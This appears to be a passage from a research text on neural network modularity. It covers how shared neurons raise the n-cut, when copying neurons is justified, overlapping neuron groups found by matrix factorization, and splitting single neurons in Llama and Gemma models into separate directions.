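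A small example shows how sharing a neuron between tasks can raise the n-cut. Two tasks each have an input, a private hidden neuron and an output, and both tasks also use a shared hidden neuron $s$. All eight connections have weight 1. Whichever task we assign $s$ to, two edges cross between the groups, whose volumes are 10 and 6, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/6 = 0.53. If the two tasks never occur together, we can replace $s$ with two copies, one for each task. The graph then splits into two disconnected parts, and the n-cut is 0.

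We should copy neurons only where the evidence supports it, because otherwise we could give every edge its own pair of nodes, and any network would look perfectly modular. The modes of Tigges and colleagues offer a natural limit of one copy per causally distinct role. Modes defined by circuits also carry over when we reorder or rescale the neurons, so the resulting groups can be equivariant. But the number of modes depends on how finely we cluster the circuits, and a fair baseline would need the same number of copies.

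Matrix factorization can also find overlapping groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) records a layer's activations on many tokens in a matrix $A$ and approximates it as $A \approx ZY$. Each column of $Z$ is a sparse combination of neurons, and a neuron can appear in several columns. $Y$, which has no negative entries, gives the strength of each combination on each token. The resulting features steered models better than existing unsupervised methods and a strong supervised baseline, which suggests that combinations carry information that single neurons do not. However, a factorization that minimizes squared error would give more weight to neurons with large activations unless each neuron's activations were first put on a common scale.

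A single neuron may have parts. Researchers have split neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it into several directions, each linked to a set of vocabulary words, and switching off one direction disabled only some of the neuron's responses or effects. Overlapping groups can represent such a neuron if its membership depends on which part is active, but a partition that assigns each neuron to one group would have to ignore the differences between its parts.
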